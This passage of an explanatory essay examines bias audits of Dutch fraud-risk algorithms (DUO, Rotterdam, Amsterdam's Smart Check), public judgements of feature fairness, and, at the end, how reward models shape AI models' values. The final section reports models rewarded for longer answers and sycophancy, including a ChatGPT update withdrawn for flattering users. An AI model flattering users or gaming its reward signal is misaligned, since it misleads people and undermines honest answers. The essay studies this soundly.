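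PwC called bias "plausible" but declined to say whether the checks were lawful. The first official ruling came from a politician, Dijkgraaf, who told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that he had concluded from PwC's research that the checks indirectly discriminated. In March 2024 he apologised on behalf of the government.

### The formula and the caseworkers

Better figures arrived in May 2024. At DUO's request, Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, matched records of more than 300,000 students to data on where they and their parents were born. It released only totals for groups, so neither DUO nor its auditor learned any individual's origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to compare students of non-European background, who made up 22% of recipients in 2014, with students of Dutch origin:

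| Step in 2014 | Rate for students of non-European background, compared with Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| Formula rated the student high risk | 2.0 times |
| Caseworkers selected the student for a check | 6.2 times |
| Same, among students rated high risk | 5.5 times |
| Same, among students rated low risk | 1.8 times |
| Student received a visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

The formula caused part of the disparity, and the caseworkers added to it. If they had drawn names at random from the high-risk students, the ratio would have stayed at 2.0.

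Caseworkers followed written instructions that contained further proxies. When choosing whom to check, they favoured students who lived with relatives or had many housemates relative to the floor space, and they skipped student houses. Residents of student houses usually interview potential housemates, and according to research cited by PwC, this can shut out students with a migration background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate what caused the skew in manual selection.

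In the last row of the table, students of non-European background had 6.2 times the chance of selection but only 3.0 times the chance of a visit that found nothing. Checks on them therefore seem to have ended in a finding of misuse more often, unless DUO selected many of them without completing a visit. This is weak evidence that the caseworkers were looking in the right place, because a finding required very little. One student whom Amnesty International interviewed lost the larger grant because inspectors saw few of her belongings at her grandmother's home. She had already packed for an internship in Curaçao and was leaving five days later. Algorithm Audit concluded that the available data could not show whether the groups differed in actual misuse, because the random samples were too small.

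The stronger defence of the old procedure is that it found misuse more often than random checks did. By PwC's calculation, DUO found misuse in 31% of the cases it selected for further investigation. Random checks after June 2023 found it in only 0.54%, according to the ministry, which wants to build a new risk-based system. The figures are not fully comparable, because after June 2023 DUO also began to let students supply evidence after a visit. Even so, a gap that large suggests that something in the old procedure predicted misuse.

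Not every feature in DUO's risk profile necessarily predicted misuse. According to a ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer, DUO's internal review found that the statistical link between type of education and misuse was too weak. Distance from parents is more obviously connected to pretending to have left home. If DUO had tested its features separately, it could have dropped type of education in 2012 and used the evidence to debate whether to keep distance.

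### The regulator, the court and the refunds

In November 2024 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that DUO's algorithm was discriminatory and therefore unlawful, as Computable reported. In PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), the authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, says that people tend to associate discrimination with origin, religion or sexual preference, but that distinguishing between people in any other way without justification is "just as much discrimination". On that view, DUO would have needed a good reason to treat vocational students as suspects even if their education had not correlated with origin.

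Amnesty International thought the authority's assessment was incomplete because it had not tested each criterion against each protected ground or worked through whether anything could justify the differences. Amnesty also argues that the formula discriminated by social position because it marked vocational students as riskier, which the government has not acknowledged. The authority was also late, although its predecessor had advised on the bill that introduced the checks, according to an answer to the Tweede Kamer.

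In October 2024, a district court had already annulled DUO's decision against one student because inspectors had visited her home on the basis of a discriminatory profile. According to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*, the judge held that DUO had obtained its evidence illegally and that the home visit proved too little anyway. Other students could now expect to win on the same ground, so the new minister, Eppo Bruins, offered refunds to everyone DUO had penalised after such a selection since 2012, about 10,000 people. He set aside €61 million, with €47 million for the students and €14 million for the cost of processing the refunds.

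That comes to roughly €4,700 per student. Bruins accepted that some of the money would go to people who had cheated, which he called undesirable but unavoidable.

| Body | What it decided or established | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Nearly all students in the lawyers' cases had a migration background | Whether the same was true of everyone DUO checked |
| PwC | Selection was probably biased, and nobody had validated the formula | Whether the checks were lawful |
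| Algorithm Audit, with Statistics Netherlands | The size of the disparity at each step | Whether actual misuse differed between groups |
| Data Protection Authority | DUO's use of the algorithm was unlawful | Which students should get money back |
| District court | One student kept her grant | Cases that nobody had brought |
| Ministers | An end to the formula, an apology and refunds | Which of the refunded students had misused the grant |

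### Searching for bias without data on origin

Few auditors can count on a statistics office to match their records. Holstege and colleagues used the DUO case to test a method for auditors who have no data on protected attributes. It is "unsupervised", meaning that nobody tells the program which groups to compare. The auditor first chooses an outcome to examine, in this case whether the formula rated a student high risk. The method then works as follows:

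1. Start with 80% of the students in a single cluster and set the rest aside.
2. Take the cluster in which the outcome varies most and split it in two, so that students with similar education, age and distance end up together.
3. Keep the split unless one of the halves is smaller than a set minimum.
4. Repeat until no further split is possible.
5. Assign the remaining 20% of students to the nearest cluster, and test whether each cluster's high-risk rate differs from everyone else's.

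The fifth step guards against false alarms by testing the clusters on students whose data the program has not yet used. Holstege and colleagues also used a stricter significance threshold when they tested several clusters. In simulations with no real bias, the two precautions together prevented false findings.

On the 2014 data, after the removal of students whose risk was unknown, the method found three clusters among 214,599 students:

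| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly higher professional students | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mostly vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The program produced the third column without any data on origin. The researchers then added the last column from Statistics Netherlands totals to check whether the cluster with the most high-risk ratings matched the group that the earlier audit had found to be disadvantaged. It did, and data from 2019 gave a similar result.

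This success is more modest than it may appear. The program sorted students by the same three features that made up the score, so it was almost bound to find that vocational students living near their parents scored highly, which anyone could have learned by reading the formula. The important finding, that 41% of that cluster had a non-European background, came from the statistics office's totals. Without them, an auditor would have had to suspect the connection and look for evidence elsewhere. The method should be more useful for a complex model, where nobody can find such patterns just by reading the weights.

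The test also covered only the formula, but the larger disparity arose when caseworkers chose students from the list. Holstege and colleagues could not use proven misuse as the outcome, because DUO had reviewed only 3,179 students by hand.

Finding a cluster does not establish unlawful discrimination, so people have to make that judgment. Under EU law, unequal effects are lawful if the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. People therefore have to decide whether catching a few more false claims is worth extra home visits for students who did nothing wrong. They also have to choose which outcome to examine, because an auditor who examined unfounded visits instead of risk ratings would have been investigating a different complaint.

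### Published advice as precedent

Algorithm Audit has tried to structure such deliberation, and calls the result "algoprudence", a play on jurisprudence. A mixed commission considers a real algorithm and publishes its reasoning, so that others who face a similar question can start from it. The organisation presented one of these rulings to the Dutch minister for digitalisation in November 2023, according to Leiden University's *Algoprudence*.

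The case came from Rotterdam, which used a learned model from 2017 to choose welfare recipients for re-examination. An article on the site of the Rainforest Journalism Fund puts the number of variables at 315 and reports that some proxies for ethnicity stayed in the model after an outside audit, although the city had tried to remove them. In El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, a commission of five ruled on 17 variables. Its members were an ombudsman, a researcher from another ombudsman's office, two legal academics and an alderman from the city of Tilburg. They accepted six variables and rejected eleven. The reasoning is clearest for these:

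| Variable | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an appointment without notice | Accepted | It bears on whether the person is cooperating |
| Age | Accepted | Nobody chooses their age, but there can be good grounds for using it |
| Postal code, low literacy | Rejected | Both are proxies for origin |
| ADHD, visits to a psychologist | Rejected | The law may forbid the use of mental health |
| Assertiveness, professional appearance | Rejected | Officials cannot score them objectively |
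| Sector of work experience | Rejected | The job market changes, so last year's pattern may not hold |

The other accepted variables were reminders to send in documents, participation in back-to-work schemes, household type, and a rule that lowers benefits for adults who share a home. The commission also rejected sex, number of children, the reason for an appointment and the means of contact.

These reasons include both of the complaints that "spurious" can refer to. Work experience failed because the pattern might not last, and postal code failed because using it would be unfair even if the pattern lasted. The commission considered a simpler test, excluding whatever people cannot change, and found that it did not work. People cannot change their age, and many cannot freely choose where they live.

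The most useful part of the advice concerns what the variable is used for. Low literacy probably predicts mistakes on a benefits form, and the commission would have been more willing to allow it if the city had used it to offer people help with the form. It rejected the variable because re-examination in practice felt like an accusation and caused stress. The same feature, with the same correlation, can therefore be a legitimate reason to offer someone help but an unacceptable reason to investigate them. None of the three definitions of a proxy takes account of what happens to a person after selection.

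The commission also rejected Rotterdam's learning method, XGBoost, which combines the results of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. The city could have explained a selection only by telling people how many trees favored it because of their age and how many because of their household, an explanation nobody could contest in practice. The commission preferred simpler models, combined with regular random checks to show whether a profile kept selecting the same group.

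DUO's formula discriminated, even though it would easily have passed the test of explanation. The agency could have written to a student, "We selected you because you are 18, attend a vocational college and live two kilometres from your parents." The list of approved variables would not have helped DUO much either. Household type was acceptable in Rotterdam, but DUO's caseworkers relied on household details, among other things, when they skewed the selection of students. El Aazani and colleagues sensibly tell organisations to weigh each variable again in their own setting, so a variable's approval in one setting is of limited use as a precedent in another.

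The commission's advice came too late to change anything for the people Rotterdam's model had scored. The city had stopped using the model in early 2022, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its entry in the national algorithm register. The commission addressed its advice to every municipality that might build another such model, including Amsterdam, which piloted its own.

### Access, money and standards

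All the audits of DUO depended on someone else's cooperation. Algorithm Audit could measure disparities by origin only because DUO requested the data from Statistics Netherlands, which it did only after the scandal broke. PwC relied on the documents and people that the ministry and DUO made available, and did not verify the information it received. Two former ministry officials refused to take part. In Rotterdam, journalists obtained the technical files through freedom-of-information requests. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked on that case, writes that independent audits are rare because of proprietary code and privacy concerns, and that public agencies can be reluctant to commission audits that the public will see.

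Those who commission an audit usually pay for it, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Algorithm Audit's first report, *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, described DUO's formula as "effective and simple". A few months later, once it had the data on origin, the organisation found strong bias. The missing data explain the change well enough, and the second report was hardly lenient, but the first could have reassured its readers.

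The arrangement for Rotterdam was better because the city did not commission the advice. Algorithm Audit paid the commission members from public and philanthropic grants, but one of its regular funders is the Dutch interior ministry, and much of its work concerns the government. The evaluation of the clustering method was not independent either, since all seven authors had worked for Algorithm Audit, which offers the tool.

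Auditors also lack agreed standards. PwC took its threshold from American employment practice because it found no European threshold. Even in New York, where the law mandates audits of hiring tools, auditors must choose many of their own criteria. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* refers to the "current absence of generally accepted standards" for auditing algorithms. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same system, and a company or agency could hire the one whose criteria suit it.

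No auditor in either Dutch case could order anyone to act. That matters less when a minister is under pressure to act, as Dijkgraaf was. Without the news reports, DUO could have set aside a critical audit, much as the ministry did with the warnings of 2010. The best protection would probably be for the statistics office to regularly publish selection rates by origin for every large fraud-control system. Publication would not depend on the goodwill of the agency being checked, and the figures would have exposed the disparity at DUO within a year or two.

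### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take steps to detect and correct them. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits. Rotterdam already classes its old model as high-risk in its register entry.

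Testing for bias often requires data that privacy law restricts. The EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Holstege and colleagues note that lawyers still disagree about how this exception fits with the EU's general privacy law. In the DUO audit, group totals were enough to measure the disparities, which suggests a safer route where a statistics office is willing to help.

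As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring systems they were already using into compliance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the 2026 date to as late as December 2027.

The Act may not cover a rule like DUO's. Holstege and colleagues list the Act among the laws that prohibit such profiling, but Amnesty International considers it unclear whether the formula would count as an "AI system". Amnesty's doubt is well founded, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. If the Act doesn't cover such rules, an agency could avoid its testing duties by choosing the weights by hand, as DUO did, although discrimination law would still apply to the results.

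In 2024, Amnesty International wanted governments to prohibit risk profiling unless they could guarantee that it would not discriminate. Its 2026 report *Automating Suspicion* recommends that all states prohibit risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. A ban would remove the need to judge each feature, but it would leave agencies with random checks, which in the Dutch case found misuse by about one in every 185 students.

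## Amsterdam's welfare model and the judgement of affected people

Auditors examined DUO's checks only after the agency had been penalising students for a decade. Amsterdam, by contrast, consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates before it used a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. The city dropped some of the features the council had objected to and continued the project for another 20 months.

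### How the city chose 15 features

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to take over this first screening, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the result of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

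An earlier Amsterdam system, the Fraud Scorecard, had used education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. The final version of Smart Check left out gender, nationality and age, and its developers also avoided postal codes because these could be proxies for ethnic origin. The 15 remaining features included the applicant's assets, any previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city chose a type of model that shows staff how much each feature contributes to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to staff for further checks.

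The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from what caseworkers had found suspicious and what investigators had concluded. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted the labels from these investigations were open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

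### Four measures of the same bias

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although none of its features recorded nationality or sex, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

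The city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before replacing theirs. The caseworkers' bias was the opposite of the model's, as they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

Whether the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
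| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the second measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The measures conflict because the investigators recorded different rates of error for the two groups. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigation. If the investigators were harder on non-Dutch applicants, that caused part of the difference.

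Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. This does not give equal treatment to applicants who need no investigation. Only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants were in that position. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to match the Dutch share of 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation (13.7/40.3), compared with 26% of the equivalent Dutch applicants.

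To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Suppose, for example, that the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled that way. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups contribute about 50 labelled cases. The developers then apply the opposite weights to people without the label, 0.83 for Western nationalities and 1.25 for non-Western ones, so nationality is no longer correlated with the label in the weighted data. The model never receives anyone's nationality, although the developers need it to set the weights.

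After this reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. But the gap in the table's second measure grew. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and that gap, which the city had not examined, also grew.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city used the reweighted model on real applications between April and August 2023. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025) reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. Staff then went through a six-question checklist before sending anyone to an investigator. Applicants could refuse to have their data scored, but none did.

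The bias had now reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports could not explain the reversal. Chance may have played a part, because the numbers were small. If 250 of the 408 flags were wrong and half the applicants were women, a 22% difference would mean about 137 women and 113 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

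Accounts of the model's performance differ. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that the city investigated more people and was barely more likely to find a problem. Lighthouse suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, since the model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases were suspicious. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, but not necessarily less bias.

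In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Çapkurt, vice-chair of Amsterdam's personal data commission, objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and thinks the question is how much bias is acceptable. Caseworkers, who would not have met the alderman's standard either, resumed the screening.

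### What the Participation Council objected to

The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare policy. In late 2021 the Smart Check team presented the model's purpose, data and features to the Council and asked for its formal advice. After two more meetings, the Council concluded that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte had all approved the project.

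openresearch.amsterdam records three objections:

- **Features.** Treating year of birth, among other variables, as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory.
- **Proportionality.** The city would process a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The Council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- **Control.** The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

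The pilot figures help show what the Council meant by proportionality. Suppose 3% of the 1,582 applications, or about 47, were fraudulent. Even if the model had caught every one, at least 361 of the 408 people it flagged would not have committed fraud. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt when it later reclaims the money.

Only the complaint about year of birth was an objection to a feature. The developers met it by removing age, and they also cut the number of variables. The city overrode the other two complaints, which no choice of features could have met. Even a model with 15 unobjectionable features would still have profiled every applicant to find a few cheats.

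Someone can also accept the system but reject a feature, or accept a feature only if it is used to offer help. The commission on Rotterdam's model was inclined to take the second position on low literacy. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and urged it to stop, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

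The Council's advice was not binding. openresearch.amsterdam says that citizen participation played a "crucial role" and that the final decision reflected the Council's concerns. This gives the city too much credit, since Groot Wassink acted on the results of a pilot that the Council had asked the city not to run. The elected city council had little more influence beforehand. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

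In January 2024, soon after the model ended, the city council abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that it was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor with 6 to 12 members. The city executive must expressly consider any advice that arrives on time, but may still reject it. The executive also appoints the members, and nobody who sat on the old council may join.

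### A survey on bail decisions

The Participation Council spoke for a group of about 35,000 people without polling them. Researchers have tried to learn more systematically which features people consider fair, but they have mostly asked the general public. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans, 196 of them experienced online workers and 380 chosen to resemble the population. They told respondents that judges in Broward County, Florida, used a program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. Respondents then rated how far they agreed that it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

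The online workers answered as follows. The remaining respondents were neutral:

| Information about the defendant | Fair (5–7) | Unfair (1–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
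| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Most respondents thought five of these ten features were unfair, although none of them is race or sex. The representative sample ranked the features similarly but agreed less.

The researchers also asked about eight properties of each feature. People were more likely to call a feature fair if they thought it was relevant to the decision, reliably measured, within the defendant's control, or a cause of breaking bail. They were less likely to if they thought it was private or could create a vicious cycle. Whether the feature burdens a protected group, and whether membership of such a group causes it, made no significant difference, though discrimination law would put these two properties first.

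Take the safety of the neighbourhood, for which the sample question was "Is there much crime in your neighborhood?" Its average rating was 3.14. To measure agreement, the researchers used

consensus = 1 − H / ln 3, where H = −Σ p ln p

and p is the share of people who answered fair, neutral or unfair. The result is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the three answers are equally common. With shares of 30%, 7% and 64%, H is about 0.83 and ln 3 is about 1.10, so consensus is roughly a quarter. For current charges it is 0.78.

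Relevance mattered most. Each extra point for relevance multiplied the odds of someone calling a feature fair by 2.47. Suppose one respondent gives neighbourhood safety 2 points for relevance and has a 10% chance of calling it fair, which is odds of 1 to 9. A second respondent who gives it 6 points but agrees about everything else has odds 2.47⁴, or about 37, times as high, which is a chance of about 80%. Four extra points for the risk of a vicious cycle would only halve the odds.

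A single formula based on the eight properties predicted 88% of the online workers' verdicts, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people mostly reason about fairness in the same way but disagree about the properties, especially the causal ones. If so, better data on causes and effects could bring their verdicts closer together.

That conclusion is probably too hopeful, because relevance is only partly a question of fact. The survey asked whether information was "relevant for making this decision". A person who thinks courts should not judge defendants by their neighbours may answer no, even if neighbourhood crime predicts missed court dates very well. The formula would then predict one moral judgement from another. Reliability and causal links are more factual, but each had a much smaller effect.

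### Politics, experience and self-interest

A later survey tested whether the verdicts depend on who is asked. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) asked 329 Americans how fair it was to use each of eight features, this time including age, sex and race. People across the political spectrum ranked the features in much the same order, but those on the left generally considered each one less fair to use. A panel's politics could therefore determine how many features it rejects, even if its members agree on which are least fair.

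Personal experience of similar decisions also made a significant difference. This supports including affected people, although the survey measured experience broadly. About 15% of respondents had attended a bail hearing, but they could include defendants' relatives and lawyers as well as defendants. The 23% who had served on a jury had experience of the courts, but jury service does not teach someone what it is like to be assessed by a court as a defendant.

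Other characteristics seem to matter less. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe a study by Albach and Wright that covered six settings, including bail, loans and unemployment aid. Judgements were mostly consistent across settings, and only 21 of 4,536 possible links between a rating and a respondent's sex, race or education were significant. Self-interest had a clearer effect in a study by Wang and colleagues, where people judged an algorithm less fair if it decided against them.

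People's verdicts may also depend on how the system is explained to them. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, reports that explaining a system's decisions made people think it fairer in some contexts and less fair in others. An agency that writes the explanation for its own consultation could therefore influence the answer.

### The case for letting affected people decide

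People on welfare know things about a feature that a developer cannot learn from the data. Smart Check, for example, counted an applicant's addresses. Someone may have several because they are hiding another household's income, or because they left a violent partner and slept at friends' homes. A person who has lived that way can point out the second explanation before a model treats the two cases alike. Individual applicants had less chance to offer such explanations. The application form told them about the algorithm, but Çapkurt found it unclear whether the city told flagged applicants why the system had picked them.

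The other argument is based on consent. Investigators can enter an applicant's home, so the applicant has a stronger claim to a say than a data scientist who will never face a visit. All 1,582 applicants could have opted out and none did, but this is weak evidence of consent, because someone who needs money for rent may fear that refusing will look suspicious.

Neither argument shows who may speak for the group. Fifteen people cannot know the circumstances of all 35,000, and those who volunteer for a council may have more time or stronger views than the rest. Under a change described in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), recipients or representatives of their organisations must hold at least six of the new council's seats, but all six could go to representatives.

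Recipients' interests also conflict. Reweighting helped applicants with a non-Western nationality but worsened the position of full-time parents relative to people without children. Two affected people, such as a migrant without children and a Dutch single mother, could reasonably vote in opposite ways. If the larger group wins, a majority of recipients has imposed a burden on a minority. Drawing a council's members by lot would make it more representative but would not remove this conflict.

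Critics of participation have also long worried that agencies consult people so they can say they did. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American planning scholar Sherry Arnstein placed consultation on the fourth of eight rungs and classed it as tokenism, because it gives people no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. The Participation Council's experience fits that description fairly well. The council got age removed but could not stop the pilot.

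### Vetoes and binding votes

A binding vote would answer Arnstein's complaint, but the result would depend heavily on the voting rule. Applied to the ten features in the bail survey, four possible rules would permit these:

| A feature is allowed | Number allowed | Which features |
|---|---|---|
| Unless most people call it unfair | 5 | Charges, own record, substance abuse, job and housing, personality |
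| If most people call it fair | 4 | The same without personality |
| If two-thirds call it fair | 3 | Charges, own record, substance abuse |
| If nine in ten call it fair | 2 | Charges, own record |

Higher thresholds protect minorities from features that a majority would impose on them, but they also remove useful information. A court or legislature would still need to forbid some features outright, since a majority could vote to use race.

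*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes a more flexible kind of vote, in which participants can give a factor some weight without having to accept or reject it. They worked with a charity in Pittsburgh that passes surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped to build a model of how they would weigh factors such as distance and poverty. The models were then used to vote on where each donation should go. The method suits a charity whose participants broadly share a goal, but it might work less well between a welfare office and the people it suspects.

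Dutch works councils, which employees elect, can already veto a whole system for monitoring staff, because the employer needs their consent to introduce it. If a council refuses, the employer can ask a court for permission, so the council cannot block a reasonable plan indefinitely. A similar rule for welfare would have required Amsterdam to persuade either the Participation Council or a judge before running the pilot.

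Such a veto seems better suited to the whole system than to individual features. A developer can test whether the number of addresses predicts errors, and recipients can correct the interpretation through advice. But the developer has no special knowledge of whether finding a few dozen frauds justifies profiling everyone, because that is a question of values. Taxpayers also have a stake in the answer, which is a reason to let a court or the elected council override a refusal, provided the court or council gives public reasons.

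A veto can also keep a bad process in place. If the Participation Council had been able to block Smart Check in March 2022, caseworkers would have kept wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists that the Council had always called the existing process discriminatory. A vote on the model alone would not have let her change that process.

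## Value-laden judgements in general-purpose AI

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to year of birth because the city had shown it a list of the model's features. A general-purpose AI model has no such list. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude whether a rental applicant's criminal record should count. A tenant-screening model would have a target, such as missed rent, and its developer could delete the column for convictions. The assistant has no single target, and the landlord has not said whether the aim is to collect rent, protect the neighbours or treat the applicant fairly. The assistant's answer draws on patterns learned from a vast amount of writing about crime, housing and fairness.

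A criminal record is a contested feature because Black Americans are more likely to have one. It may also be a weak predictor of how a tenancy turns out. In *Success in Housing*, Cael Warren (2019) studied about 10,500 households in affordable housing in Minnesota and found that 11 of 15 types of offence made no significant difference to whether a tenancy ended badly. The other four raised the chance by 3 to 9 percentage points. These tenants had already passed some screening, so the results might differ for a private landlord's applicants.

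A landlord who accepts those figures still has to decide whether a few percentage points justify turning someone away. One landlord's rule affects a few flats, but an assistant can give the same advice to everyone who asks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

### How a reward model learns what people approve of

Developers first train a language model to continue text and then train it to give answers that people prefer. In the classic method, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

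P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If 60% of raters prefer A, for example, its score should be about 0.41 higher than B's. The developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best trade-off between the two is

new odds of A over B = original odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty.

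This can turn a modest majority among raters into a model that almost always gives the majority's answer. Suppose answer A is that the landlord should ignore old convictions, answer B is that the choice is the landlord's, and the original model gave each half the time. With β at 0.1, a 60–40 split among raters in favor of A makes the trained model about 58 times as likely to give A as B, so it gives A 98% of the time. Actual training only approximates this, but the 40% who preferred B have almost no influence on the result.

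The raters are also few. About 40 contractors made the comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. Nobody asked them to write a rule on criminal records. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote in 2023 that human feedback had until then determined a model's values "implicitly".

A reward model has the same weakness as a credit model because it uses whatever correlates with its target, in this case approval. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that much of the improvement in reward scores during training came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the gains from the full reward model.

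Agreement with the user is another such correlate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, found in human comparison data that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's stated views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users excessively. One cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

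### When a correlate of approval is a defect

Calling length a defect assumes that the longer answer is no better. That is true if the assistant pads its reply to the landlord with pleasantries. But a longer reply might mention that Colorado bars landlords from considering most convictions more than five years old, which could save the landlord from a lawsuit and the applicant from an unlawful refusal. To measure how much of the preference for length is spurious, a researcher has to hold quality fixed, so someone must first define quality.

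Agreement is harder to classify. If the landlord writes, "I think anyone with a record will be a bad tenant," an assistant that agrees is endorsing a factual claim that Warren's figures contradict. If the landlord instead writes, "I'd rather take a small financial risk than refuse someone who has served their sentence," agreeing respects a choice that is the landlord's to make. A developer who penalised all agreement would produce an assistant that argues with people about their own priorities. The developer therefore has to separate facts from values, but some statements, such as "people with records are dangerous", contain both.

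Political slant raises the same problem even when the developer aims only at truth. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay et al., 2024) found that reward models trained on pairs of true and false statements tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones, although the researchers had tried to avoid political content in the training data. People might disagree about whether the models had learned an irrelevant correlate of truth, such as a style of writing, or whether some of the left-leaning statements were better supported. Settling this would require examining each statement, and no experiment could verify the many that concern what a government ought to do.

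### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers now write down much of what raters once decided implicitly. Anthropic's main document is a constitution from January 2026. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the company uses it directly in training, including to rank responses. A model, rather than a contractor, can compare two answers to the landlord against written principles.

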